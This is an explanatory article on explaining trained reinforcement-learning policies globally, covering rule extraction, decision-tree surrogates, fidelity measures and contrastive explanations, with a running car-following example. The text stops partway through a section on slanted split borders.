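# Explaining when and why a trained policy behaves differently: rules, self-explaining models and global summaries

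## What a global explanation of a policy has to say

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many agents now choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights what it will choose. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to describe these choices in a form people can follow. Some of their methods explain a single decision, while others describe the agent's behaviour as a whole: what it does in different situations, how it differs from the agent it replaces, and why.

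### States, actions and return

Researchers write the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a state s, a description of its situation, usually as a list of numbers. It picks an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), the transition function, and pays out a reward R(s,a), a single number. The return is the total reward over a run. Many definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

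return = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

A policy π maps states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action per state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected return goes up. Much of the theory runs on a further quantity, the action value Q(s,a), which is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For a deterministic policy,

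Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Q(s′,π(s′)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states.

Suppose a car is following another car along a road. The state consists of the gap to the car ahead, in metres, and the following car's speed, in metres per second. The actions are accelerate, hold and brake. The reward increases with distance covered and includes a large penalty for a collision. One possible policy brakes whenever the gap is below 20 metres. At larger gaps, it accelerates if the speed is below 25 metres per second and holds otherwise.

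Knowing an agent's reward function is not enough to know its policy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a Pac-Man agent that earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for each ghost it ate. Trained on these unmodified rewards, the agent went mostly for normal pills, which were worth the least.

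### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as why the car braked just now. A global explanation describes the policy across all states, or all the states it visits. Local explanations are easier to make exact. *STACHE* (2025), a local method for tasks with discrete states, exhaustively searches the alternatives to one state, so its explanation matches the policy perfectly. A global description of a large network is usually an approximation, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that one simple model fitted across a whole domain may smooth away distinct regimes. For example, a single linear formula for the car's pedals would misdescribe both hard braking at short gaps and cruising on an open road, because it would average the two.

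A second distinction is where the explanation comes from. *TREX* (2026) describes the usual division between intrinsic methods, which restrict the agent to structures that people can understand, such as a decision tree, and post-hoc methods, which leave a complex network as it is and interpret it after training. Intrinsic methods produce self-explaining models, in which the policy and its explanation are the same object and so cannot differ. Post-hoc global methods often fit a surrogate, a simpler model that people read in place of the trained policy but that may imitate it inaccurately.

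A global explanation also has to settle which states it covers. The policy above never drives the car to a gap of 3 metres at 40 metres per second, yet a network trained to follow it would still return an action for that state. The choice of states hardly matters in a small world. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, used a maze of 20 by 20 squares and drew 10,000 sample states from it at random. But random sampling scales badly as the number of inputs grows, as Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORCAID*. They instead run the policy, group the states it visits, and record the policy's action at slightly perturbed copies of the group centres. They perturb the centres because a surrogate's small errors carry it off the policy's usual path, so it must also have learned what the policy would do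 there. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use only states on the path, recording every one the policy visits over 1,000 episodes, or complete runs. Neither procedure supports claims about conditions far from those the policy met, so a rule that fits every visited state is still a guess about how the policy would drive on ice if it never did so during those runs.

### Two senses of behaving differently

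The car brakes at a gap of 10 metres and accelerates at 60 if it is below top speed. That is one policy acting differently in different states. Now let engineers retrain the car so that it brakes earlier at speed. The new policy differs from the old one, in some states and not in others:

| Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 20 | any | brake | brake |
| 20 to below 40 | up to 15 | accelerate | accelerate |
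| 20 to below 40 | above 15, below 25 | accelerate | brake |
| 20 to below 40 | 25 or more | hold | brake |
| 40 or more | below 25 | accelerate | accelerate |
| 40 or more | 25 or more | hold | hold |

Narayanan and colleagues give a formal target for each sense. A complete explanation is a function that people can read and that returns the policy's action in every state:

e(s) = π(s).

A contrastive explanation describes how a policy π differs from a policy π₀ that the reader already knows. It returns π(s) wherever π(s) ≠ π₀(s), and "same as contrast" everywhere else. For the retrained car, the complete explanation has to cover every row of the table, while the contrastive one needs only one rule and a default: the car brakes when the gap is at least 20 but below 40 and the speed is above 15, and otherwise acts as before.

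How much length a contrastive explanation saves depends on how much the old and new policies overlap. Two words fully describe a car that always brakes, but the contrastive description is longer because it must exclude the states where the old policy also braked. A contrastive explanation is also useless to readers who do not know the old policy, and Narayanan and colleagues found in a user study that it had no general advantage even for people who had memorised an old policy.

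Definitions of disagreement between policies vary slightly. Gajcin and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it as two policies choosing different actions in the same state. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, define a "diverging state" as one where both the actions and the next states differ. They also want an explanation to state the consequences of the change. In their example, a fitness app proposes a new routine by telling a user who mostly does cardio that weightlifting afterward, instead of stretching, will improve fat loss. That explanation includes a condition, a change of action and an outcome, but the two formal definitions cover only the condition and the change of action.

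### When, and three kinds of why

An explanation of when a policy acts gives a condition on states, such as "the car brakes when the gap is below 20." An explanation of why can give at least three different things. Suppose the new policy brakes at a gap of 30 and a speed of 20. The explanation could cite the inputs that drove the choice, perhaps the speed more than the gap. It could cite the effect of braking, such as a lower chance of collision. Or it could cite the training, in which the engineers may have added simulated runs where the car ahead stops suddenly.

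A rule fitted to a policy's behaviour can correctly predict when the policy brakes but be misleading about why. Suppose the car's state includes a third input, the brightness of the brake lights ahead, and that bright lights and short gaps occur together in the states the policy visits. A rule about the gap and a rule about the lights would then both predict the policy's braking almost perfectly, so their accuracy wouldn't show which input the network relies on. The difference matters behind a lorry with broken brake lights, where a policy that relies on the lights might not brake.

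Different kinds of reasons also help people understand different things about an agent, so one kind cannot replace another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared people who saw the rewards an agent expected, people who saw saliency maps (pictures marking the parts of the input that most affect the choice), and people who saw both. Of the 46 participants who remarked that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the rewards. Participants who saw saliency maps were better able to notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it expected to die.

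The literature covers the three questions unevenly. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that explain an action by the importance of its inputs and roughly thirty that explain it by expected outcomes. Among the methods for whole policies, the survey mentions three works that look for the states with the most influence on training. Even tools that separate the questions may give the same kind of answer to all of them. For example, *Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface that lets users ask the three questions in its title about a policy, but according to Saulières it shows the input features that matter in every case. The training question is also the hardest to answer well. One technique, the influence function, estimates how the model's parameters would change if a training example were given more weight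 or removed. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it has performed poorly on large language models, possibly in part because a change in parameters need not change behaviour.

Saulières covers more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, and 88 of them make the policy itself readable. Of these, 54 learn a readable policy directly, though some of their authors were not aiming at explanation, and 34 fit a surrogate, which is a decision tree in half the cases. Another 29 summarise a policy through recorded sequences, critical states or scores for the inputs, and only two of these compare one policy with another. A further 49 make the task's own states, rewards or transitions readable, and ten offer visual tools. Cheng and colleagues sort explanations into four levels, according to whether they point to input features, states within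 a run, training data or the model. An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues (2022), which has the same title as Saulières's, keeps a separate category for summaries of long-term behaviour, on the grounds that people need them to judge an agent's overall competence.

### Fidelity, return and size

Three measurements recur in tests of surrogates. Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate π̂ picks the same action as the policy:

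fidelity = (number of states with π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of states tested).

Where actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, exact matches are very rare, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the average squared error between the two actions instead. The second measurement is the surrogate's return when it performs the task itself, divided by the policy's return. A good imitation should score close to 1. The third is size, a proxy for how hard the explanation is to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count parameters. Narayanan and colleagues used the depth of a decision tree and its number of leaves, the end points that each specify an action. Their small trees had depth 3 and four or five leaves, and their large ones had depth 5 and nine or ten leaves.

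A shorter explanation tends to match the policy less closely. *Context-Adaptive Inference* expresses this trade-off as minimising the surrogate's misfit on a chosen set of cases plus λ times a penalty for complexity. A larger λ means giving up more accuracy for brevity, and the right value depends on the reader.

A surrogate with higher fidelity does not always earn a higher return. Qian and colleagues imitated a policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with two surrogates. A decision tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to score each action, agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the return. They conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That makes sense for someone who plans to use the surrogate in place of the policy, but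 for someone who wants to know what the original policy does, a surrogate that earns twice as much is a warning, because it must be acting differently in states that affect the return.

High fidelity can mean little when a policy mostly repeats one action. One policy that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded runs, so every surrogate matched it trivially. If the car accelerates in 90% of the states it visits, the rule "always accelerate" has a fidelity of 90% but leaves out all the braking. "Fidelity" also has a second meaning in this field. Cheng and colleagues describe tests that disturb the features or states an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. Scores from these tests are not comparable with rates of agreement.

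### How much a state matters

Plain fidelity counts every state equally. A common way of weighting them uses action values. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and its worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), taken over the actions a.

On an empty road, the car's three actions might be worth 60, 59 and 58, so the state's importance, the gap between its best and worst actions, is 2. Close behind a slowing lorry, braking might be worth 50, holding speed 45 and accelerating −100, so the importance is 150. A surrogate that makes mistakes only on the empty road loses little value.

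Variants of the measure pick out different states. The original measure finds states where some mistake would be disastrous. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead subtracts the second-best value from the best, which finds states where only one action is good. The lorry scores only 5 on this version, since holding is nearly as good as braking. Mishra and colleagues call a state critical if the best action earns much more than a random one, which puts the lorry at about 52.

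All of these need action values, which some training methods never produce, so researchers must estimate them separately. A large gap also doesn't always mark a state that a person would want explained. Luss and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the best-minus-worst measure to a small Pac-Man game where the agent had to eat food. The states it ranked as important had Pac-Man right beside the food, where eating and turning away differ most in value but almost anyone would know what to do.

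## Rules that state which action is taken where

The most direct way to describe when a policy takes an action is to write a rule, such as "brake when the gap is below 20." For policies that choose from a short list of actions, most rule-finding methods follow the same steps. Researchers run the trained policy and record each state and the action the policy took. They describe each state in readable features, such as "lava ahead," and fit a rule model that predicts the action from those features. The model's rules then give the conditions for each action. Where the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, methods like ORCAID instead fit a simple formula in each region of the state space.

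The choice of features limits what the rules can express. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted decision trees to the neural networks controlling simulated drones that search a grid for targets and send each other messages. Trees that used only the 14 raw numbers each drone received, such as its position and velocity, matched the network's action in 78.2% of states. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of teammates in radio range, raised the match to 97.9%. But the network may not compute anything like these features, so even an accurate rule may not describe how the network chooses its actions.

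### Answering "when do you do that?"

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a method that lets people ask a robot when it takes a given action. A programmer writes a set of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the state, and attaches an English phrase to each. To answer "When do you brake?", the method collects the recorded states in which the robot braked and turns each into a row of true and false values. It then looks for the shortest Boolean formula that covers those rows, using the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which repeatedly merges rows that differ in only one predicate.

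Suppose the car from the previous section has two predicates, "the gap is short" (below 20 metres) and "the speed is high" (25 metres per second or more). Under the old policy, it brakes when the gap is short and the speed is high, and also when the gap is short and the speed is not high. These two cases differ only in speed, so the explanation can omit speed and become "I brake when the gap is short." The car holds its speed in only one case, so that explanation needs both predicates and is "I hold my speed when the gap is not short and the speed is high."

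This method can fail to give a useful answer. If the only predicate were "the speed is high," the car would brake both when it was true and when it was false, and the formula would reduce to "always." Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, found this failure in practice. They recorded 10,000 steps of trained agents on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on MountainCar, where it rocks a weak car out of a valley. With two levels per feature, the Hayes and Shah method produced no explanation for either. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Because the method treats each action separately, it can give the same condition for two different actions.

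Terra and colleagues fix the method by describing what usually happens instead of everything that happened. For each action, they group similar states with a clustering algorithm, discard the rarest patterns in each group, and keep only the feature values shared by all the rest. The answer is a list of these conditions joined by "or." They also allow more than two levels per feature, such as "low," "medium" and "high," and set the cut-offs by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, but a fixed template writes the answer, because the language models they tried for writing answers left out some information.

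They then test the explanation by turning it back into a policy. If a state meets the conditions for several actions, they choose the action that the original policy took most often under those conditions. If it meets none, they use the nearest condition. With two levels per feature, the repaired method was about as accurate as the original method on the two tasks where both worked. In a simulation of mobile-phone antennas, the repaired method matched 72.6% of the policy's actions and the original method matched 72.0%. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the figures were 41.4% and 42.8%, but the repaired method needed an average of 24 conditions instead of 57. Increasing the number of levels from two to five raised average accuracy across four tasks from 74.7% to 80.2%, and the average number of conditions from about 15 to 20.

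Accuracy was again a poor guide to return. In the antenna simulation, the network earned an average reward of 0.554 per step. Rules that matched 70.4% of its actions earned 0.544, while rules that matched 80.2% earned 0.505. On MountainCar, some rule sets completed the task in some runs. On CartPole and LunarLander, the rules did badly, which Terra and colleagues attribute to a few wrong actions in critical states.

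### Trees that imitate a network

A decision tree tests one feature at each branching point, such as whether the gap is below 20, and each leaf gives an action. The path from the top to a leaf is a rule. Every state follows exactly one path, so a tree cannot give two actions for the same state.

The simplest way to get a tree is to run the network, record its states and actions, and fit the tree to them. The tree can match the network closely on the recorded states and still fail when it acts on its own, because a mistake can lead to states the network never visited, for which the tree has no training data. For example, a tree that brakes slightly late may bring the car to a gap of 8 metres at high speed. The network always braked earlier, so the recordings contain no such state. Suppose the tree makes a mistake in 0.1% of the states on the network's path, and each run lasts 200 steps. If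 mistakes had no further effects, the tree would make about 0.2 mistakes per run. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong, and the expected number of mistakes is about 20. This worst-case number grows with the square of the run's length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) addressed this with a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first imitator.
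2. Run the imitator and record the states that it reaches.
3. Look up the action the network would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to the data, fit a new imitator to all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The data then include the states that the imitator's own mistakes lead to, along with the network's way of recovering from them.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) applied this idea to decision trees in a method called VIPER. They also weighted the states, because a small tree can't match the network everywhere and should be right where mistakes are expensive. The weight of a state is

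w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), taken over the actions a,

where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy from s. If the network picks the best action, this is the same as the importance I(s) from the previous section. The empty road there had an importance of 2 and the state behind the slowing lorry had 150, so VIPER would draw the lorry state 75 times as often when it samples data for the next tree. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

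These weights favour a high return over describing the policy equally accurately in every state. A VIPER tree may be wrong about when the car speeds up on an empty road, because errors there barely reduce the return. The method also needs a simulator and access to the network, so it cannot work from old recordings alone.

### Faithful trees that nobody can read

A tree can match a network very closely and still be far too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal's trees for teams of five drones reached 97.9% fidelity at a depth of 15, with about 1,801 leaves per drone. At one minute per leaf, reading one drone's tree would take 30 hours. Fidelity fell to 95.4% at a depth of 12 and 91.2% at a depth of 10. A depth of 20 added only 0.4 points and required about 4,201 leaves.

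Farooq and Iqbal intended the full trees mainly for a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events such as collisions. For human auditors, they suggest extracting the parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. This is a sensible use of a large tree, but it doesn't explain the drones' overall behavior.

They also looked at the states where the trees and networks disagreed. In 68% of these states, at least three other drones were in radio range, while only 7% were close to a collision. The trees therefore gave nearly the right collision risk, 0.3% compared with 0.2% in simulations of the networks. Their estimate of how often the drones caught all three targets in time was less accurate, at 43.8% compared with 48.2% for the networks. The same 2.1% of wrong actions barely affected the collision risk but noticeably affected the capture rate, which a single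 fidelity figure would not show.

### Pruning

Quinlan (1987) noted in *Simplifying Decision Trees* that accurate trees were often too complex for experts to understand, and compared several ways of shrinking them. One method, reduced-error pruning, replaces a branch with a single leaf whenever this adds no errors on data that wasn't used to build the tree.

Some errors reduce a policy's return much more than others, so counting errors is not enough to judge a pruned tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) run the tree in its environment after each change and measure its return. They start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate trained networks, and compare three ways of pruning them. The first limits the tree's depth. The second turns a node into a leaf when most of the training states that reach it share an action. The third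 counts how often the tree uses each node and removes the least-used ones, as long as the return stays high enough. After each pruning step, they merge any two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

The minimum return in the third method depends on the return after the last accepted cut. Let R₀ be the original tree's return, R the return after the last cut, Δ the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ an absolute floor. The next tree must earn at least

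min( max(R − Δ, Φ), R₀ − Δ ).

For example, suppose R₀ is 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. If the last tree's return was 185, the next tree's must be at least 175. If the last tree's return was 210, the next tree's need only be 190, so one lucky result does not block all later cuts. Losses can add up over many cuts, but the return can never fall below 160. To save time, the method removes nodes in batches and splits a batch in half if the return falls too far.

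This third method generally did best. It cut the CartPole tree to six leaves while maintaining performance. The results for a version of LunarLander with continuous controls were less tidy:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

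The tree with 32 leaves earned higher returns than the one with 126. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes helps by removing branches that fit noise. But returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations between 91 and 164 for the trees in this table, so some of the differences between trees may be due to chance.

A pruned tree that earns a good return may still describe the network poorly. Ringer and Tokic accept or reject cuts based on the tree's return and do not check whether the tree still chooses the same actions as the network. On the ordinary version of LunarLander, even the unpruned tree earned 233 while its network earned only 149, so the two must have behaved differently. Pruning rarely used branches can also remove important behaviour from the explanation. For example, a car rarely has to respond to a stopped lorry, and if none appears in the test runs, removing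 the branch for that response will not lower the measured return.

### Boolean rules by column generation

Another approach is to limit the size of the rules from the start. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, search for the most accurate rule that fits within a fixed limit. Their rules are ORs of ANDs. The retrained car from the previous section brakes according to such a rule:

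IF gap < 20 OR (gap < 40 AND speed > 15) THEN brake.

Each part between the ORs is a clause, and the rule applies if at least one clause is true. A clause costs 1 plus the number of its conditions, so "gap < 20" costs 2 and the other clause costs 3. The learner chooses a set of clauses to minimise

(braking states that no chosen clause covers) + (for each non-braking state, the number of chosen clauses that cover it),

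subject to a total cost of at most C. The second term counts a non-braking state twice if two clauses wrongly cover it, which keeps the problem linear and so easier to solve.

If the program could list every possible clause, it could hand the whole problem to a standard solver. But the number of clauses doubles with every additional condition, and 50 conditions already allow about 10¹⁵ of them. Column generation avoids the list. It starts with a few clauses and solves an easier version of the problem in which it may select a fraction of a clause. The solution comes with a price μᵢ for each braking state i, which measures how much the total error would fall if that state needed no covering. It also gives a price λ for the limit, which measures how much the error would fall if C were one unit larger. The program then searches for the clause k with the lowest score:

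score(k) = (non-braking states that k covers) − (sum of μᵢ over the braking states that k covers) + λ × (cost of k).

A negative score means that adding the clause can reduce the error. The search for such a clause is called the pricing step. It is an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each condition that the clause might include, so it does not need to list every possible clause.

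Suppose engineers record 100 states from the retrained car. It brakes in 25 states with a gap below 20, and in 15 more with a gap from 20 to 40 and a speed above 15. It does not brake in 10 slow states with a gap from 20 to 40, or in 50 states with larger gaps, 45 of them at speeds above 15. The limit C is 5, and the only clause so far is "gap < 20." The 25 states it covers have a price of 0 and the 15 uncovered states have a price of 1. The limit is not yet binding, so λ is 0. Three candidates for the next clause then score as follows:

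| Candidate clause | Non-braking states covered | Sum of prices covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed > 15 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| gap < 40 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| gap < 40 AND speed > 15 | 0 | 15 | −15 |

The program adds the last clause, which brings the rule's complexity to exactly 5 and its error to zero. In larger problems it repeats the two steps until no clause has a negative score. It then solves the problem once more using only the clauses it has found, this time selecting each one fully or not at all. The resulting rule may not be the best possible, since the best might need a clause the search never generated. But if the program solved every pricing step exactly, no rule within the limit can have a lower error than the fractional solution, so users can see how much better a rule could be.

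The limit can change what a reader learns about the policy. When C is 2, the rule can have only one clause with one condition. The best of the three available conditions is "gap < 40," which makes 10 errors, while "gap < 20" makes 15. The rule would then have the car brake at any speed whenever the gap is under 40 metres, and would omit the effect of speed that the engineers had introduced.

The learner makes only yes-or-no distinctions, so a policy with n actions needs a chain of n − 1 learners. For example, the first can separate braking from everything else, and the second can separate accelerating from holding among the remaining states. Later rules apply only to states that the earlier learners passed down the chain, and an early mistake sends a state to the wrong learner. Yao and colleagues adapt the same learner to describe where two policies differ.

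### Rules for an agent among lava

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) applies these rules to an agent that walks to a goal on a five-by-five grid. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, and stepping into lava ends the run. Its network takes an image of the whole grid as input. McCarthy and colleagues trained the agent three times from different random seeds and ran each version on 500 test grids. The agents reached the goal in 97.0% of the 1,500 runs.

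To describe each state, they recorded whether each cell in a three-by-two block in front of the agent held lava, a wall, the goal or nothing. One learner predicted whether the agent would turn or go forward, with an accuracy of 80%. A second predicted whether a turn would be to the right or the left, with an accuracy of 84%. The last column of the table gives the share of matching cases in which the agent took the predicted action:

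| Predicted action | Condition | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | lava ahead | 0.99 |
| Turn | wall ahead | 0.58 |
| Turn right | wall on the left | 0.88 |
| Turn right | goal on the right | 1.00 |
| Turn right | lava ahead and ahead to the right | 0.85 |
| Turn right | lava ahead, empty ahead to the right, empty on the left | 0.69 |

An accuracy of 80% is not very impressive here, because the agent went forward most of the time. McCarthy and colleagues also report an F1 score of 62%, which combines the share of predicted turns that were real with the share of real turns that the rules predicted. If that score refers to turns, the two figures imply that the agent turned in roughly 16% to 36% of states, so the rule "always go forward" would have been right 64% to 84% of the time. The most useful part of the summary is the near-perfect rule about lava, which shows that the agents almost always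 avoided a fatal step.

The weak rule about walls is more interesting to someone looking for bugs. With a wall directly ahead, the agents went forward anyway in 42% of recorded cases, which achieves nothing. Many agents may briefly bump into walls, or a few may get stuck. After an agent walks into a wall, the image stays the same, so a policy without randomness will repeat that choice until time runs out. McCarthy and colleagues did see runs that ended with the agent stuck in one place. Each of those runs could add many identical mistakes to the data, while a run that ends in lava adds only one, so the figures of 0.58 and 0.99 aren't directly comparable. Counting how many separate runs the wall mistakes came from would help a debugger judge how common the problem is.

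McCarthy and colleagues suggest using such rules as constraints, for example by forbidding the agent to go forward into lava or a wall. These constraints would stop the wasted steps but would not explain what in the image led the network to take them.

A rule can also be weak because features are missing. The last rule in the table, which applies when the agent has lava ahead and free space on the left, has an agreement of only 0.69. The agent's choice of turn probably depends on where the goal is, but the features include the goal only if it lies within the six cells. Alternatively, both turns may be equally good, in which case no feature would predict the choice.

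### When several actions are equally good

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) deals with ties by recording a set of acceptable actions for each state. The set contains every action whose probability under the policy is at least 90% of the highest. If a policy gives "right" a probability of 0.46 and "up" 0.44, the cut-off is 0.414 and both count as correct.

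They fit rules with CN2, an algorithm from 1989 that finds one good rule, sets aside the states it covers, and looks for the next. The rules form an ordered list, and each applies only if no earlier rule did. To choose among candidate rules, Coppens and colleagues use the score

(n/N) × (p/n − P/N),

where the rule covers n of the N states, its action is acceptable in p of those n, and that action is acceptable in P of all N. The score is high for rules that cover many states and are right more often than average. In the set-valued version, a state with two acceptable actions counts as correct for either of them.

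In Coppens and colleagues' first example, an agent has to reach the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid with a patch of mud near the middle. From most squares, going up and going right are equally good. Standard CN2 needs a single label per state, so they picked one of the best actions at random, and the algorithm needed many rules to cover the irregular pattern of labels. The set-valued version needed only two rules, which send the agent right until it reaches the edge and then up. These rules ignore the mud, so a refinement step replaced them with seven that restored optimal performance.

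Coppens and colleagues also tested the method on a level of a Mario game, where the agent received 2,400 inputs describing the 100 squares around Mario. They obtained ten rules from 50 recorded runs. In one rule, Mario goes right when a brick and a red coin are at certain positions. But when following the rules, Mario jumped too often, jumping being the most common action, and could not finish the level.

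To refine the rules, Coppens and colleagues ran the original policy and recorded each state where the rules would have given a different action. They added those states to the training data of the rule responsible and ran CN2 again, starting from that rule. The new, more specific rules sit beneath the old ones, so a reader can start with the ten general rules and look up details when needed. Over 50 runs, the refined rules obtained about as much reward as the original policy. However, they are much harder to read than the general rules, and one of them has seven conditions. Unlike DAgger, this procedure collects states that the original policy visits, so it might miss states that only the rules would reach.

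Allowing for ties between equally good actions makes rules shorter, but the rules may no longer match what the agent does. The two rules for the grid have the agent go right first, while the actual agent might go up first or zigzag. These routes are equally good, but someone who used the rules to predict the agent's next step would often be wrong. The rules may still be enough to understand the agent's goals, because they describe a policy that is as good as its own.

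### Rules about any object

All the rules so far refer to fixed features, which is awkward when a state contains many similar objects. A self-driving car at a junction might have to slow down for any of 14 other vehicles, and a decision tree would need separate tests for each. Inductive logic programming learns rules with variables instead, such as "slow down if some vehicle X is crossing and X is close."

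In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use this approach with a system called ILASP. They supply the predicates, such as whether a vehicle is in the same lane or closer than a given distance. For each recorded state, the rules should produce the agent's action and no other, and ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that does this. In the rules for the junction, the car adjusts its speed mainly according to its distance from crossing vehicles. For robots that carry shelves in a simulated warehouse, one rule was to move forward when the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

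These rules are easy to read, but in the warehouse they explained only a small part of the behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measure the activation rate, which is based on the following share for each action:

(times the agent took the action and the rules also produced it) / (times the agent took the action).

The activation rate for the whole rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even for the finished agents, the rules failed to produce most of the actions the agents took. The rate does not count cases where the rules produce an action that the agent did not take, so a rule to go forward in every state would have an activation rate of 100% for going forward. A high rate is therefore weak evidence that a rule is right, though a low rate does show that the rules are incomplete.

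The rates for individual actions are more informative. At the junction, the rules captured speeding up and slowing down well but did worse on keeping a constant speed. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the car keeping its speed in many situations, at both low and high speeds. It may be better to treat such an action as the default and write rules only for the exceptions.

Veronese and colleagues also compare rule sets from different stages of training using two distances. The syntactic distance depends on how many rules the sets share word for word. The semantic distance depends on how often they produce the same actions in the same states. During training at the junction, the semantic distance to the final rules settled more steadily than the syntactic one, because the wording kept changing after the behaviour had mostly stopped changing. Someone who compares an old and a new policy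 by reading their rules side by side could therefore see differences that don't affect what the policies do.

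## Regions with a simple controller in each

A rule that names one action suits a car that can only accelerate, hold or brake. Many policies instead output a quantity that varies smoothly with the state, such as a steering angle or a motor's force. Suppose a cart has drifted x metres from its mark and its policy pushes it back with the force

a = clip(−2x, −1, 1),

which means that the force follows −2x but never goes below −1 or above 1. Three regions with a formula in each reproduce this policy exactly:

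| Region | Force |
|---|---|
| x ≤ −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 < x < 0.5 | −2x |
| x ≥ 0.5 | −1 |

Rules that give one constant force per region can only approximate the slope with steps. If the force may be off by at most 0.05, each step can cover a force range of 0.1. The force falls by 2 across the middle region, so that region alone needs 20 rules, and halving the allowed error doubles the number of rules. The reader would also have to work out from 20 numbers that the push is proportional to the drift.

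A tree with constant leaves can perform a task successfully and still misdescribe the policy it was fitted to. In their student project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted such a tree to a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between pushes to the left and to the right, while the network made smooth corrections.

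### Linear formulas in the leaves

A linear model tree splits on one input at a time, like an ordinary decision tree, but has a linear formula in each leaf. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) fits one to a network that docks a simulated ship. The network receives nine inputs, such as the ship's velocity and its distance from the berth, and sets five controls: the force and angle of two rotating thrusters and the force of a third, fixed one. Each leaf holds five formulas, one for each control. Over 1,000 runs, the tree's settings were off by an average of 8% to 9% of each control's range. When the tree steered the ship, it failed about 3% more often than the network.

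The tree had 681 leaves, at depths from 5 to 15. Each leaf had five formulas of up to ten numbers, so the tree could contain 34,050 numbers. Gjærum and colleagues accept that nobody can follow the whole tree, although each split and formula is readable by itself. A companion paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), adds that people can still follow parts of it.

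The tree is more useful for explaining single decisions. For the leaf that applies, Gjærum and colleagues score each input f by its share of the formula's output,

I(f) = c(f) × x(f) / (sum of |c(j) × x(j)| over all inputs j),

where x(f) is the input's value and c(f) is its coefficient. These scores ignore the splits that led to the leaf, which can hide the reason for an action. When the cart has drifted by more than 0.5, its formula is the constant −1 and the coefficient of x is 0. The formula then gives the drift no credit, though the drift is the only reason for the full push. Gjærum and colleagues saw the same problem in the ship's explanations during stretches where a thruster's force stayed flat.

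### Slanted borders

Trees often need many leaves because single-input splits cannot follow the policy's borders. Suppose another version of the car brakes whenever it is less than 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. In metres and metres per second, it brakes when

gap < 1.5 × speed.

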